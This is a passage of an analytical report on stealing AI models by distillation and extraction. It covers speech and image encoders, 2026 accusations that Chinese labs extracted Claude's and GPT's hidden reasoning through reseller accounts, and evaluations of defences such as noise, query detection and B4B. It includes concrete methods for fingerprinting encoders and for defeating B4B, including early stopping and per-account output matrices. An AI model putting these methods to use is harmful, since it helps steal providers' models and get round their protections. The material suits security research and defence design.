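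Later work suggests that neither advantage is essential. *uDistil-Whisper* (2024) filters machine transcripts without human ones, and also cites an experiment in which a student beat its Whisper teacher, on average, across Arabic dialects. NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2 can't have inherited Whisper's encoder weights, because its encoder has a different design. Canary learned largely from *Granary* (2025), a collection of recordings in 25 languages that was transcribed by Whisper large-v3 and filtered from 1.06 million hours to 643,000. In *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3*, Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues (2025) report that Canary transcribes English better than Whisper large-v3 and ten times as fast.

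Whisper's licence permits this distillation. Canary's training data also included 227,000 hours with human labels, so it isn't a clean test of what machine transcripts alone can do. But a developer with some human transcripts can use another company's recogniser to label the rest of their audio. A developer with very few could start from a public encoder such as wav2vec 2.0. In either case the service replaces human transcribers, and the developer may have little interest in reproducing the model behind it.

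Machine transcripts also contain the recogniser's mistakes. According to *Pseudo2Real* (2025), the mistakes that student models inherit include missed rare words and errors on accented speech. Liu, Zhu and colleagues warn in *ReHear* (2026) that such errors can accumulate during training. Whisper sometimes invents text when nobody is speaking. To keep Canary from learning this, Sekoyan and colleagues added 36,000 hours of audio without speech, paired with empty transcripts.

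Inherited mistakes raise a copy's fidelity and lower its accuracy, so a thief who wants a good product will try to remove them. *Pseudo2Real* describes a way to do this for a kind of speech that has no human transcripts. The developer first takes speech that does have them and trains two versions of one model, one on the human transcripts and one on machine transcripts. The difference between their weights is then a rough correction for machine errors:

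θ_corrected = θ_new + λ(θ_human − θ_machine).

Here θ_new holds the weights of a model trained on machine transcripts of the new speech, and λ sets the size of the correction.

Another option is to use several recognisers, whose mistakes are likely to differ. Prakash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used a language model to reconcile the recognisers' transcripts, then trained a new recogniser on the result (*Better Pseudo-labeling with Multi-ASR Fusion and Error Correction by SpeechLLM*). A model trained this way on the output of commercial services wouldn't be a faithful copy of any of them.

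### Labels, and the encoder behind them

To copy a speaker classifier, Afonja and colleagues generated three million synthetic clips in ten rounds of 300,000. The target classifier assigned each clip to a speaker, and they kept at most 1,000 clips per speaker, which left 222,593 for training. Without this limit, the clips would have clustered around a few speakers and made the copy worse. Even with the limit, the clips covered only 78 per cent of the speakers on the target's list. The copy was right a little under 85 per cent of the time, compared with 94.3 per cent for the target.

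The synthetic clips helped less than the earlier comparison with real ones suggests. The copy that scored 64.8 per cent with real VoxCeleb clips was trained for only 40 passes through its data. In another run with 80 passes, 92,607 real clips gave 73.5 per cent, so the synthetic clips added about 11 points. Clips from LibriSpeech, the corpus the target had learned from, helped far more. With 83,170 of them, the copy matched the target almost exactly.

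Afonja and colleagues suspect that audio classifiers are harder to copy than image classifiers because their deeper layers are specific to the task. In one test, they gave the attacker some layers in advance. The first layer helped whether it came from a model trained on LibriSpeech or VoxCeleb, but later layers helped only if they came from the LibriSpeech model.

A company building a classifier today may well put it on top of a pretrained encoder. If the encoder is public, an attacker who can identify it needs to copy only the small model on top. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, found a way to identify the encoder by querying the finished service, though they tested it only on image encoders. The attacker takes a photograph x and a candidate encoder f, starts with an image of random noise, x′, and adjusts it to reduce

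‖f(x′) − f(x)‖².

The result still looks nothing like the photograph, but f gives both images nearly the same vector, which a different encoder usually doesn't do. The attacker sends both images to the service and checks whether it gives them the same label. If one candidate encoder's image pairs get matching labels much more often than the others', the service probably uses that encoder.

Fu and colleagues made five such images for each of ten photographs. They assumed that the attacker could query the candidates but not download them, so making the images took a million queries per candidate, or up to about $100 at commercial prices. The service under attack would receive far fewer queries. With six candidates, these would be 300 artificial images and ten photographs.

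The method identified the correct encoder for 16 of 18 image classifiers and gave no answer for the other two. When Fu and colleagues removed the correct encoder from the candidates for six of the classifiers, the method wrongly identified a different encoder in one case.

Some of the 16 successes are based on little evidence. The method selects a candidate if its score is more than 1.7 standard deviations above the average. With six candidates, the maximum possible is 2.04 standard deviations, and a candidate reaches it with one matching pair out of 50 if the others have none. The method identified CLIP as the model behind a food classifier from a single matching pair.

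Copying a model is much easier when the attacker knows which encoder it uses. Fu and colleagues sent 50,000 ImageNet photographs to three classifiers built on the same encoder and collected the scores for every class. They then trained copies using that encoder, using a different one (CLIP), and using no pretrained encoder.

| Images the target classifies | Fidelity with correct encoder (%) | With wrong encoder (%) | With no pretrained encoder (%) |
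|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 photographs | 98 | 74 | 19 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 62 | 8 | 14 |
| Food | 76 | 24 | 2 |

The middle column is the fairer baseline, because any sensible attacker would start with a good public encoder. Knowing the correct encoder still gives a large advantage. That advantage shrinks if the service returns only its top label, when fidelity with the correct encoder falls to 93, 28 and 55 per cent.

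Test inputs could be cheaper to make for a speech service built on HuBERT or WavLM, because an attacker can download these encoders and use them to adjust the audio without paying for a million queries. But if the provider had fine-tuned the encoder, clips designed to match under the public version might not match under the provider's.

The remaining work could be small, because a keyword spotter like SUPERB's adds only one linear layer to the encoder. If the attacker knows which HuBERT Base layer the spotter uses, recovering the linear layer is a form of the logistic regression problem that Tramèr and colleagues solved, with 768 input features. Exact confidence scores for 769 suitably varied one-second clips, about 13 minutes of audio, would be enough to reproduce the spotter's answers.

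*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on commercial AI services, describes related results for text. Researchers have recovered the fine-tuned classification layers of a text model when they knew its public encoder. Another attack, LLMmap, uses eight queries to identify which of 42 language model versions an application runs on, with over 95 per cent accuracy.

### Kokoro

Kokoro is a small text-to-speech model, with 82 million parameters, that anyone can download and use. Its developer, who uses the name hexgrad, says on the model card that the training data was a few hundred hours of audio, including synthetic speech from the closed models of large commercial providers.

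The first version listed there appeared in December 2024, with ten voices in one language and under 100 hours of training audio. Version 1.0 followed a month later with 54 voices in eight languages. Each took 500 hours on a rented graphics processor, and together they cost about $1,000. That may not be the full cost, because Kokoro uses a published design, StyleTTS 2, and the Hugging Face site lists an existing StyleTTS 2 model as its base. The $1,000 also excludes whatever anyone paid for the synthetic speech. At December 2026 prices, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS costs $20 per million audio tokens. At 25 tokens per second, that is $1.80 an hour, so 300 hours would cost $540.

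hexgrad didn't have to buy all of it. hexgrad, in *[DATA] Synthetic Data Trade Offer*, asked other people for speech they had generated with voice models from OpenAI, Google and ElevenLabs. Contributors had to supply at least an hour for each voice or tone, divided into clips with matching text. In return they would receive a "voicepack" for Kokoro based on their data, if the next model trained successfully.

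Speech from a commercial synthesiser is convenient training data because the recordings are usually clean and the customer's text serves as an accurate transcript of each clip. If a copier collects this speech from other customers, no single account has to send an unusual number of requests. Someone who generates an audiobook and later donates the files looks like any other customer to the provider.

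Kokoro was cheap to run as well as to train. In April 2025, companies hosting it charged under $0.06 per hour of speech, about a thirtieth of the Gemini price above. The model card shows about two million downloads in a month.

hexgrad classes the synthetic speech as "permissive/non-copyrighted" data and cites US Copyright Office guidance on AI. The training data excluded speech from open text-to-speech models and from custom voice clones. Even if hexgrad is right about copyright, a provider's contract could still forbid customers to train on its output.

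Kokoro shows that a useful voice model can be trained on a small budget with some commercial output, but it is weak evidence about how well extraction works. hexgrad doesn't say how much audio came from each provider, or how much was synthetic. There is no measurement of how closely Kokoro matches any one service, and no version trained without the commercial speech to show what that speech added. The claim that Kokoro's quality is "comparable" to that of larger models comes from hexgrad.

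Kokoro also can't replace a copied encoder, because it turns text into speech and can't transcribe a recording or identify a speaker. Its example matters most to companies that sell synthetic voices, because they have to give customers finished audio, while an embedding service can return fewer layers and a classifier can withhold its scores.

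## Reported copying campaigns against commercial language models

Kokoro's developer disclosed that the model learned partly from commercial voices. Few developers disclose this, so most public evidence of copying at scale comes from companies that believe others are copying them. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and three US government agencies accused Chinese AI companies of training their models on the outputs of American language models. The accusers have good evidence of suspicious use on a very large scale, but much less evidence of how far it improved the rival models.

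A company that copies a language model for this purpose wants accuracy and has little use for fidelity, in the terms used earlier, so it doesn't need an exact replica. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described distillation as one way for developers to generate large volumes of training data automatically. Developers can combine answers from several models and throw out the bad ones.

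### The first accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's answer) with its Claude models. The report attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The laboratories mainly targeted Claude's reasoning, coding and use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which produces scores that a developer can use to train another model by trial and error.

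Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories used resellers that spread requests across many accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

This mixing makes it harder to identify who sent each request. Anthropic relied on network addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The evidence against MiniMax also includes timing. While Anthropic was watching that campaign, it released a new Claude model, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might upgrade that quickly too, but Anthropic also found that the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's published product plans.

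Other American companies made similar accusations that month. TechInformed reports that OpenAI sent a memo to a House of Representatives committee on 12 February accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. According to Lawfare, Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini models, less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's total.

### Larger numbers in September

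Anthropic's figures then grew quickly. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026) reported that Anthropic told US senators in June that operators linked to Alibaba had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese laboratories and gave counts for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from those counts, assuming that the Alibaba and Moonshot campaigns ran throughout the three months.

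| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's campaign ran at about half the daily rate of Alibaba's, although its total was much smaller. At its July rate, DeepSeek would take about four hours to make the 150,000 exchanges counted in the February report.

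The two figures for Alibaba are hard to reconcile unless its traffic rose sharply. The figure in the June letter works out to about 640,000 exchanges a day. To reach 151 million by the end of July, Alibaba would have needed at least 2.2 million a day after 5 June. That is possible, because Anthropic observed a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic may also have later linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

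There are no counts for the other two laboratories, SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it could train on Claude's answers without sending the requests itself. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect customers' questions and Claude's replies.

Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. The customers thought they were using a Chinese model but received Claude's answers, and the companies saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. The forwarded material included footage from surveillance cameras in Chengdu and working passwords for a Russian government database.

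Much of the copying targeted the models' reasoning. A current language model usually works through a problem in writing before it answers, and providers show customers only a summary of this text or hide it altogether. The full text is valuable for training because it contains the steps as well as the result. Anthropic says that Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all got Claude to write out such reasoning. It also says that Alibaba used the output to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models.

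### The US agencies and OpenAI

The National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI made broader accusations on 8 September. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies have taken "billions of tokens" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work on AI.

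The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's best-known figure, a training cost of $5.6 million, because it leaves out the cost of the data that DeepSeek obtained from American models. This objection is fair and applies to any copied model. DistilHuBERT, for example, was cheap to train only because someone had already paid to train HuBERT.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract hidden reasoning that began in the first week of July. The operators manipulated the models through ordinary interactions, without breaking into a database or breaking OpenAI's encryption. *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Downing, 2026) reports 16,000 extraction requests from 4,000 accounts. The average of four requests per account is far below Anthropic's figures, but OpenAI counted attempts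 to get at hidden reasoning, while Anthropic counted every exchange it linked to a campaign.

In November OpenAI gave more information about how widespread distillation of its models is. It now bans thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts a week for coordinated distillation, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

### How far to trust the attributions

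Nobody outside these companies and agencies can check most of the evidence. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its September attributions, but it hasn't published the logs behind them. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence linking people associated with Moonshot to parts of the campaign it reported. The agencies list the models and skills they say DeepSeek and Moonshot targeted, but not the traces that connect the traffic to either company.

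The accusers also have something to gain. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the Chinese laboratories and want strong controls on exports of advanced chips. In February Anthropic argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for those controls. These interests are a reason to want evidence that others can examine, although they don't make the accusations false.

The reports agree about several companies, but they may not be independent. Anthropic and OpenAI face some of the same resellers, and Anthropic shares what it finds with other laboratories and the authorities. If the agencies relied on the companies' data, their advisory gives the accusations more authority but adds little new evidence.

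The advisory's timeline for DeepSeek is inconsistent. NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek collected data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, and that R1 came out in early 2025. Yet their list of the models DeepSeek copied includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek could have used these for later versions, but not for the original R1. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so training on its outputs differs from copying a model that its owner keeps private.

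Anthropic's account is more convincing because it is more specific, and because some of the accused allegedly used Claude for their engineering. According to Anthropic, SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, and Zhipu used it to clean the reasoning it had collected. If this is accurate, Anthropic saw some of the copying directly and didn't have to infer everything from the number of requests.

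The number of requests alone would be weak evidence of copying, since heavy use through a reseller can have other explanations. Many people in China presumably want Claude for ordinary work and can't buy it directly. Engineers at a rival company may use it to write code or to compare it with their own model. Anthropic looks for tens of thousands of near-identical prompts sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all aimed at one narrow skill, a pattern few ordinary customers would produce. But some of the resellers' accounts that Alibaba used also carried traffic for DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the number of exchanges attributed to each company is probably less certain than the totals.

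### The replies

Alibaba did not immediately respond when a reporter asked about the September accusations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

The Chinese government reacted mainly to what the United States might do next. Martindale (2026) reported on 18 September, in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, that China had threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. That threat would make sense whether or not the accusations were true.

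Other critics question the Americans' motives. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai interprets US policy as an effort to keep access to advanced AI, and competition over it, in line with American interests. Fortune (2026) set Anthropic's February accusation beside the company's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had accused it of downloading their books in bulk from pirate libraries to train its models. The comparison is awkward for Anthropic but does not bear on whether the Chinese companies copied Claude.

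### How much the rival models gained

The agencies infer that distillation is central to the companies' work largely from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. This doesn't follow, because a company might collect far more data than it uses, or gain little from the data it uses. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures quantify the role of distillation in China's AI sector.

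The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of copying, since a single coding task can take dozens. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected. Some of Moonshot's served its customers, and only a portion are known to have been saved. Alibaba also used Claude to build research software, which could have improved its models without any copying.

A few hundred thousand good examples can still make a large difference. DeepSeek released R1 alongside smaller models that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing R1's reasoning. These models were much better at mathematics than the ones they started from. By that standard, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February look modest, and the September totals are large enough to matter. But a small, weak model has more to gain than one that is already close to the best,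 as the experiments on HuBERT showed.

Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can bring "significant uplift" with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. The September report gives no figures for this, though in October Anthropic published results on blocking distillation. Anthropic also says the gains can spread to subjects that hardly appear in the copied exchanges, including biology and hacking, because the student model picks up a general ability to reason. This would resemble a copied encoder, which can be used for tasks the copier never had in mind.

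OpenAI has described an experiment in which it trained two copies of one student model, the first on a strong model's complete reasoning and the second on the summaries and final answers that customers can see. 新智元 reports that the first copy generally did much better on cybersecurity tests. This is good evidence that hidden reasoning is worth stealing, but measuring how much a copier gains overall would require comparing both copies with one that had learned nothing from the strong model.

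The speech experiment by Hsu, Li and colleagues had a baseline of this kind. A baseline for Qwen 3.7 would require retraining the model without the data from Claude. Only Alibaba could do that, and it has little reason to publish the result.

American officials differ in emphasis. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign companies of distillation on an "industrial scale". But according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), he also said that the resulting models don't match the full abilities of the originals and compete by being cheaper. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) adds his argument that the copied models' abilities may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation. A developer who relies on copying would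 then have trouble keeping up. His account is compatible with the agencies' view that copying is central to the Chinese companies' work, since a company can depend on copying and still have an inferior product.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers keep what they gain from each generation of American models and can build on it, especially once AI systems speed up AI research. Cutting off access would stop further copying but wouldn't remove what a model had already learned.

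The gap between American and Chinese models is consistent with both copying and independent work. Just Security puts China's average lag since 2023 at about seven months and its share of the world's high-end AI computing at 14 per cent, against 74 per cent for the United States. It cites the Brookings Institution's view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories come so close with so much less computing. Copying would produce a lag, because a copier has to wait for the original to be released, but so would independent work with fewer chips. More efficient training methods could also explain why the lag isn't longer.

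The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says that the abilities of a student model, which is trained on another model's outputs, depend partly on the number of outputs and partly on the computing power available for training. The Chinese companies named in these reports are capable developers even without distillation. This makes distillation more useful to them, but also makes it harder to measure how much it contributes to their models.

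Some evidence comes from outside the companies and the government. The Stack reports that eight researchers from seven institutions found signs that Moonshot's Kimi models and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 may have drawn on the hidden reasoning of American models. This makes the accusations more plausible, but it doesn't show how much weaker those models would have been without that reasoning.

### No reports about speech

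The copiers targeted language models and mostly wanted text and computer code, but a few targets involved images. Anthropic's February report lists computer vision among Moonshot's interests, and the agencies name one of Google's image models. Neither of Anthropic's reports mentions speech or audio as a target of distillation, and the agencies' lists of models and skills for DeepSeek and Moonshot include no speech system.

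The absence of speech models from these reports is weak evidence that nobody is copying them. Anthropic, the source of most of the detailed figures, sells a model that answers in text. Companies that specialise in speech may not look for copying, or may not publish what they find.

A campaign against a speech encoder could also be much harder to notice. Hsu, Li and colleagues tried limited budgets of up to ten hours of audio, which comes to 3,000 clips of twelve seconds. Accounts in the Alibaba campaign averaged about 850 requests a day at its peak, so four accounts at that rate could send all 3,000 clips in a day. Sending all of LibriSpeech would take 288,000 requests, about a tenth of what Alibaba sent on its busiest day. Even that might look like normal traffic for a service that transcribes calls or indexes recordings.

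Resellers could make detection even harder. A company that processes customer calls could send them to a rival's speech service, return the results to its customers and keep a copy for training. The rival would receive real recordings from many people, without the repetitive prompts that exposed the campaigns against Claude. The callers' recordings would also go to a company they had never dealt with.

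## Tests of defences that act while the service is answering

A provider can try to stop the copying of its model while it happens by altering its answers, blocking or slowing customers who behave like copiers, or returning less information to everyone. Researchers have tested such defences on image encoders and language models. Nobody appears to have published a test on a speech encoder, so a company selling speech representations can only infer what would work from those results.

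### Altering every answer

Liu and colleagues tested three defences against their own attack, StolenEncoder, each of which alters the vectors that an image encoder outputs. The first keeps the k features with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the vector (0.93, −0.12, 0.41, 0.06) becomes (0.93, 0, 0.41, 0). The second rounds each number, so the same vector might become (0.9, −0.1, 0.4, 0.1). The third, feature poisoning, adds a perturbation calculated to mislead a model that trains on the altered vectors.

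Rounding did not make the copy worse. The other two defences did, but only by making the target's own vectors worse, so honest customers also received worse vectors.

Random noise has a similar weakness. Suppose the provider adds noise n, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to each of a vector's D coordinates, and the copier minimises squared error. For any input x, the expected loss is

E‖f̂(x) − (f(x) + n)‖² = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖² + Dσ².

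The surrogate does not affect the last term, so the best surrogate is still the one that matches the target's true vectors. The noise slows the copier down, but the copier can compensate by sending more queries.

Dziedzic and colleagues measured the effect on a CIFAR10 encoder with 9,000 queries. The customer trained a small classifier on the noisy vectors, while the copier used them to train a whole encoder and then trained a classifier on top. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on CIFAR10, in per cent.

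| Noise level σ | Customer, noise with mean 0 | Copier, noise with mean 0 | Customer, noise with mean 10 | Copier, noise with mean 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 66.7 | 66.3 | 67.1 | 66.3 |
| 1 | 63.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 56.9 |
| 2 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 67.9 | 56.8 |
| 3 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 64.0 | 56.9 |
| 4 | 63.1 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 55.8 |

Adding noise with a mean of zero to the service's answers affected the copy's accuracy and the customer's about equally. Noise with a mean of 10 lowered the copy's accuracy by up to ten points. Dziedzic and colleagues put the customer's loss at 1 to 2 per cent, although it was nearly five points at the highest noise level.

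That gap probably wouldn't last, although it looks useful. Almost all of the copy's loss appears at σ = 1, and quadrupling σ adds only about one more point. The damage therefore seems to come almost entirely from the constant offset of 10 rather than the randomness. A copier could remove the offset by subtracting the average of all the vectors it received, which would leave noise with a mean of zero. Dziedzic and colleagues say their copier did not adapt to the defence. Ren and colleagues' BESA (2025), which restores distorted vectors before the copier trains on them, weakened defences of this kind.

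Noise would affect some customers much more than others. A keyword spotter averages its vectors over the clip, and averaging 50 frames shrinks independent noise by a factor of √50, or about seven, but a transcription system needs the detail in individual frames. Ten hours of audio gives the copier 1.8 million frames per layer to learn from, so noise strong enough to spoil the copy would probably ruin transcription first.

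### Why it is hard to harm only the copier

Most honest customers of a classifier read only the top answer, so its owner can distort the other scores without bothering them much. Distorting an encoder's vectors is more likely to harm honest customers, because they train their own models on the vectors, just as a copier does.

Dziedzic and colleagues worked through what it would take to poison one kind of training and spare the other. The owner wants to return an altered vector ỹ in place of the true vector y. Training moves a model's parameters in the direction that reduces its loss. For a copier who uses squared error, the directions with the true and the altered vector are

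a = −(2/n) Jᵀ(F(x) − y) and b = −(2/n) Jᵀ(F(x) − ỹ),

where F is the surrogate, n is the length of the vector and J holds the derivatives of the surrogate's outputs with respect to its parameters. The owner wants a and b to be as different as possible. The customer's classifier has two such directions of its own, and the owner wants those to stay as similar as possible.

To calculate ỹ, the owner needs stand-ins for both models, which means guessing the copier's architecture and loss function. The owner also needs the customer's labels, which vary because customers use a general-purpose encoder for different tasks. Speech makes this harder, since speaker verification, emotion recognition and transcription depend on different layers, and a change that is harmless to one task may damage another.

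### Recognising copiers by their queries

Some defences look for suspicious customers instead of changing the service's answers. PRADA, a detector built for classifiers, analyses the distribution of a customer's queries. It can catch attacks that use artificial inputs but misses those that use only natural data. People who copy encoders can use ordinary photographs or recordings, so their individual queries look normal.

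Dziedzic and colleagues therefore looked for a narrower sign of copying, pairs of queries that are altered versions of the same image, which some copiers send. The service keeps a compressed record of each customer's past queries and checks whether a new query is very similar to an old one. The error rates were high. One setting flagged 7 per cent of innocent queries and missed 34 per cent of matching ones, while a stricter setting flagged 31 per cent and missed 9 per cent.

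When the service added very large noise to its answers to flagged queries, the copy's accuracy fell from about 53 per cent to between 41 and 46, while customers lost only one or two points. But in the same experiments, a copier who sent each image once, without alterations, reached 66.3 per cent, so the detector catches people using a worse attack than the simplest one available.

Normal behaviour is even harder to define for speech. One honest customer might send hospital dictation, another noisy phone calls and a third a broadcaster's archive. An attacker who sends LibriSpeech, which is made from audiobooks, looks like an audiobook publisher. Near-duplicates are also common in honest traffic. For example, a call centre's recordings may all open with the same greeting.

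### Making customers compute

Calibrated proof of work makes copying slower. Before customers can read an answer, their computer must find a suffix to add to a given string so that a hash function, which scrambles text unpredictably, turns the result into a value starting with a required number of binary zeros. Each extra zero doubles the expected number of attempts. The service sets harder puzzles for customers whose queries extract more information from the model than a normal customer's would.

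For a classifier, the service can estimate how much an output reveals about the model from the probabilities it assigns to each class. An encoder's vectors aren't probabilities, and Dziedzic and colleagues found no good substitute. The service could measure the input's complexity, but this would not show how much the output reveals about the model. Dziedzic and colleagues conclude that making customers solve a small puzzle for every query could prevent floods of requests, but that it is hard to set the right difficulty for each customer.

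A puzzle of fixed difficulty would work poorly for speech models, because the copier needs to send only about 3,000 twelve-second clips. If each clip required a ten-second puzzle, the copier would need a little over eight hours on one processor, while a company indexing a million clips would need 116 days.

### B4B

A customer usually uses an encoder for one task, whereas someone copying it wants to learn how it handles all kinds of input. Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, used this difference to design a defence that gives worse answers to customers whose queries cover more of the representation space.

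B4B divides that space into 4,096 buckets, using a hashing method that tends to put similar vectors in the same bucket. Each time a customer sends an image, the service computes its vector, notes the bucket and updates E, the share of all buckets that this customer's vectors have occupied so far. It then adds random noise with standard deviation

σ = λ (exp(ln(α/λ) · E/β) − 1).

Here α is the penalty the provider wants to impose when coverage reaches β, and a small λ keeps the noise low until then. Dubiński and colleagues chose λ = 10⁻⁶, α = 1 and β = 0.8, which makes σ almost exactly 10^(7.5E − 6).

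| Share of buckets occupied (%) | Noise level σ |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.0002 |
| 50 | 0.006 |
| 70 | 0.18 |
| 76 | 0.5 |
| 80 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 5.6 |

They based these settings on three observations. A customer who sent 50,000 queries for a single task, such as classifying clothes or house numbers, filled less than 30 per cent of the buckets. ImageNet photographs, which show many kinds of object, filled about 80 per cent after roughly 100,000 queries. Classifiers trained on the vectors were no better than guessing once σ reached about 0.5.

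Attackers could avoid the noise by spreading their queries over several accounts, so the service also transforms each customer's vectors differently. It can multiply them by a random matrix, shuffle their coordinates or pad them with constants. A customer's classifier can still learn from the transformed vectors, but vectors from two accounts no longer match.

The main test used an encoder trained on ImageNet. The figures in the table are accuracies in per cent, and all the copiers sent the encoder ImageNet photographs.

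| Who queries the service | CIFAR10 | House numbers (SVHN) |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, no defence | 90.4 | 75.5 |
| Customer, B4B | 90.2 | 75.0 |
| Copier, 50,000 queries, no defence | 65.2 | 63.1 |
| Copier, 50,000 queries, B4B | 35.7 | 19.7 |
| Copier, 100,000 queries, no defence | 68.1 | 61.5 |
| Copier, 100,000 queries, B4B | 12.0 | 20.0 |
| Copier with two accounts, 50,000 queries each, B4B | 39.6 | 23.4 |
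| Copier with six accounts, 16,700 queries each, B4B | 26.6 | 24.3 |

B4B lowered customers' accuracy by less than one point and roughly halved the accuracy of the CIFAR10 copy made with 50,000 queries. It also worked when the copier used LAION, a large collection of web images, although that copy still reached 41.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR10. Fixed noise did much worse in the same setup. At σ = 0.1 it reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent for both customers and copiers, and at σ = 10 it reduced accuracy by between 15 and more than 40 per cent for both.

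These are the best published results for a defence that protects an encoder during the attack, but a cleverer copier could probably do better against it. The noise grows as the attack goes on, so the first answers are almost clean. The copier with 100,000 queries did far worse than the one with 50,000, and stopping even earlier might have worked better still. If the service adds fresh noise each time, a copier can send the same image twice, measure the noise from the difference between the answers, and stop when the noise gets too strong.

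The protection against multiple accounts also looks weaker than the table implies. Dubiński and colleagues' copier sent the first 10,000 images through both accounts to learn a linear map between their vectors. They say that with ten accounts, this leaves no usable data for training. However, a copier needs only about 2,049 clean pairs to determine a linear map between vectors of 2,048 numbers, provided the vectors vary in every direction.

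A copier may not need the map at all. Suppose account u returns Tᵤ(f(x)), where Tᵤ multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a constant. The copier could train one surrogate f̂ with a separate output matrix Wᵤ and constant bᵤ for each account, and minimise

Σᵤ Σₓ ‖Wᵤ f̂(x) + bᵤ − Tᵤ(f(x))‖².

If the attacker trains a separate matrix for each account, no image has to go through two accounts. DistilHuBERT's loss already uses a separate matrix for each of the teacher's layers, so this would be a small change, though nobody seems to have tried it against B4B. Each account would still need enough queries to determine its matrix. Spreading 100,000 queries over the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic counted in its February report would give about four per account, which is far too few. Twenty accounts with 5,000 queries each would be more promising.

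Dubiński and colleagues also describe a transformation that turns vectors into strings of zeros and ones, which is harder to undo. It lowered customers' accuracy on CIFAR10 from 90.4 to 88.8 per cent. A random matrix could cause a larger loss for customers who use vectors for search, because it can change which vectors are closest to each other. Shuffling the coordinates or rotating the space would avoid this problem. The published tests cover only customers who train classifiers.

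B4B as it stands would be a poor fit for speech. If the service counted buckets for individual frames, a few hours of ordinary conversation would include nearly every sound in the language, and honest customers would fill the buckets as fast as copiers. Counting one averaged vector per clip would catch few copiers. The 3,000 clips in ten hours of audio can occupy at most 73 per cent of 4,096 buckets. If they fell at random, they would occupy about 52 per cent, and the noise level would be only 0.008. A provider could recalibrate the formula for speech, but a call centre with thousands of callers on poor phone lines may well cover more of the space than a copier who sends audiobooks.

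### Copiers who adapt

In work on language models, the copiers in the tests also differ from those a provider should expect. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that researchers had tested defences that alter a model's output almost only against a copier who sends each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back. They propose that researchers state, for every test, how many queries the copier can send, how many distinct inputs the copier has, and what the service lets customers send and see.

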